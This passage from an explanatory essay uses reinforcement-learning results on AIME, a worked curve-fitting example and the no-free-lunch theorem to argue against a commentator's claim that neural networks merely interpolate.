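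On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became longer, and it began to recheck its own work. DeepSeek's staff had chosen the problems, written the checking rules and told the model to reason before answering, but they had not told it how to solve the problems. A rule that checks whether an answer equals 204, for example, doesn't show the model how to reach that answer.

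The methods may have come from the basic training, though, which included a vast amount of human text, much of it mathematical. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several other models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but the original versions solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts, often hundreds. In those models reinforcement learning mostly made good solutions more frequent, which supports Bupe's case that the data matter most. But "programming" is a strange word for this process, because the programmers don't know in advance what method the training will produce.

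### Many curves through the same points

On 12 January 2026 Bupe argued that interpolation is not intelligence, because infinitely many functions fit the same data. Suppose the data are 0, 1 and 2 at *x* = 0, 1 and 2. The function f(*x*) = *x* fits them. So does

f(*x*) = *x* + *c* × *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

for any number *c*, because the extra term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 3 the extra term is 6*c*, so the function can take any value there:

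| *x* | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.6875 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The functions also disagree at 1.5, which lies between two observed points, so even interpolation requires a choice that the data don't determine. This is just as true of people, which is a problem for Bupe's argument. Someone who says that the next value is 3 has assumed that a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one. Vafa and colleagues used the no-free-lunch theorem as a starting point for their tests. According to the theorem, roughly, if any function could have generated the data, no learning method does better than another on average. Any method that works, in a brain or a computer, works because its assumptions suit the problem.

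The argument would be stronger if it addressed where the assumptions come from. A straight line is sensible if the three numbers are a worker's pay after 0, 1 and 2 hours, but probably not if they are the sizes of a growing colony of bacteria. A person can switch from one assumption to the other. In the orbit experiments, Liu and colleagues had to make the switch for the network by limiting how much of the past it could use.

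"Interpolation" is also an ambiguous term for what large networks do. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that, in data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the training examples in the strict geometric sense. By that definition, a network that reads a 784-pixel digit is nearly always extrapolating.

The available record of Bupe's posts ends on that day in January 2026. No press article or research paper has been found that quotes Bupe or answers their arguments by name.
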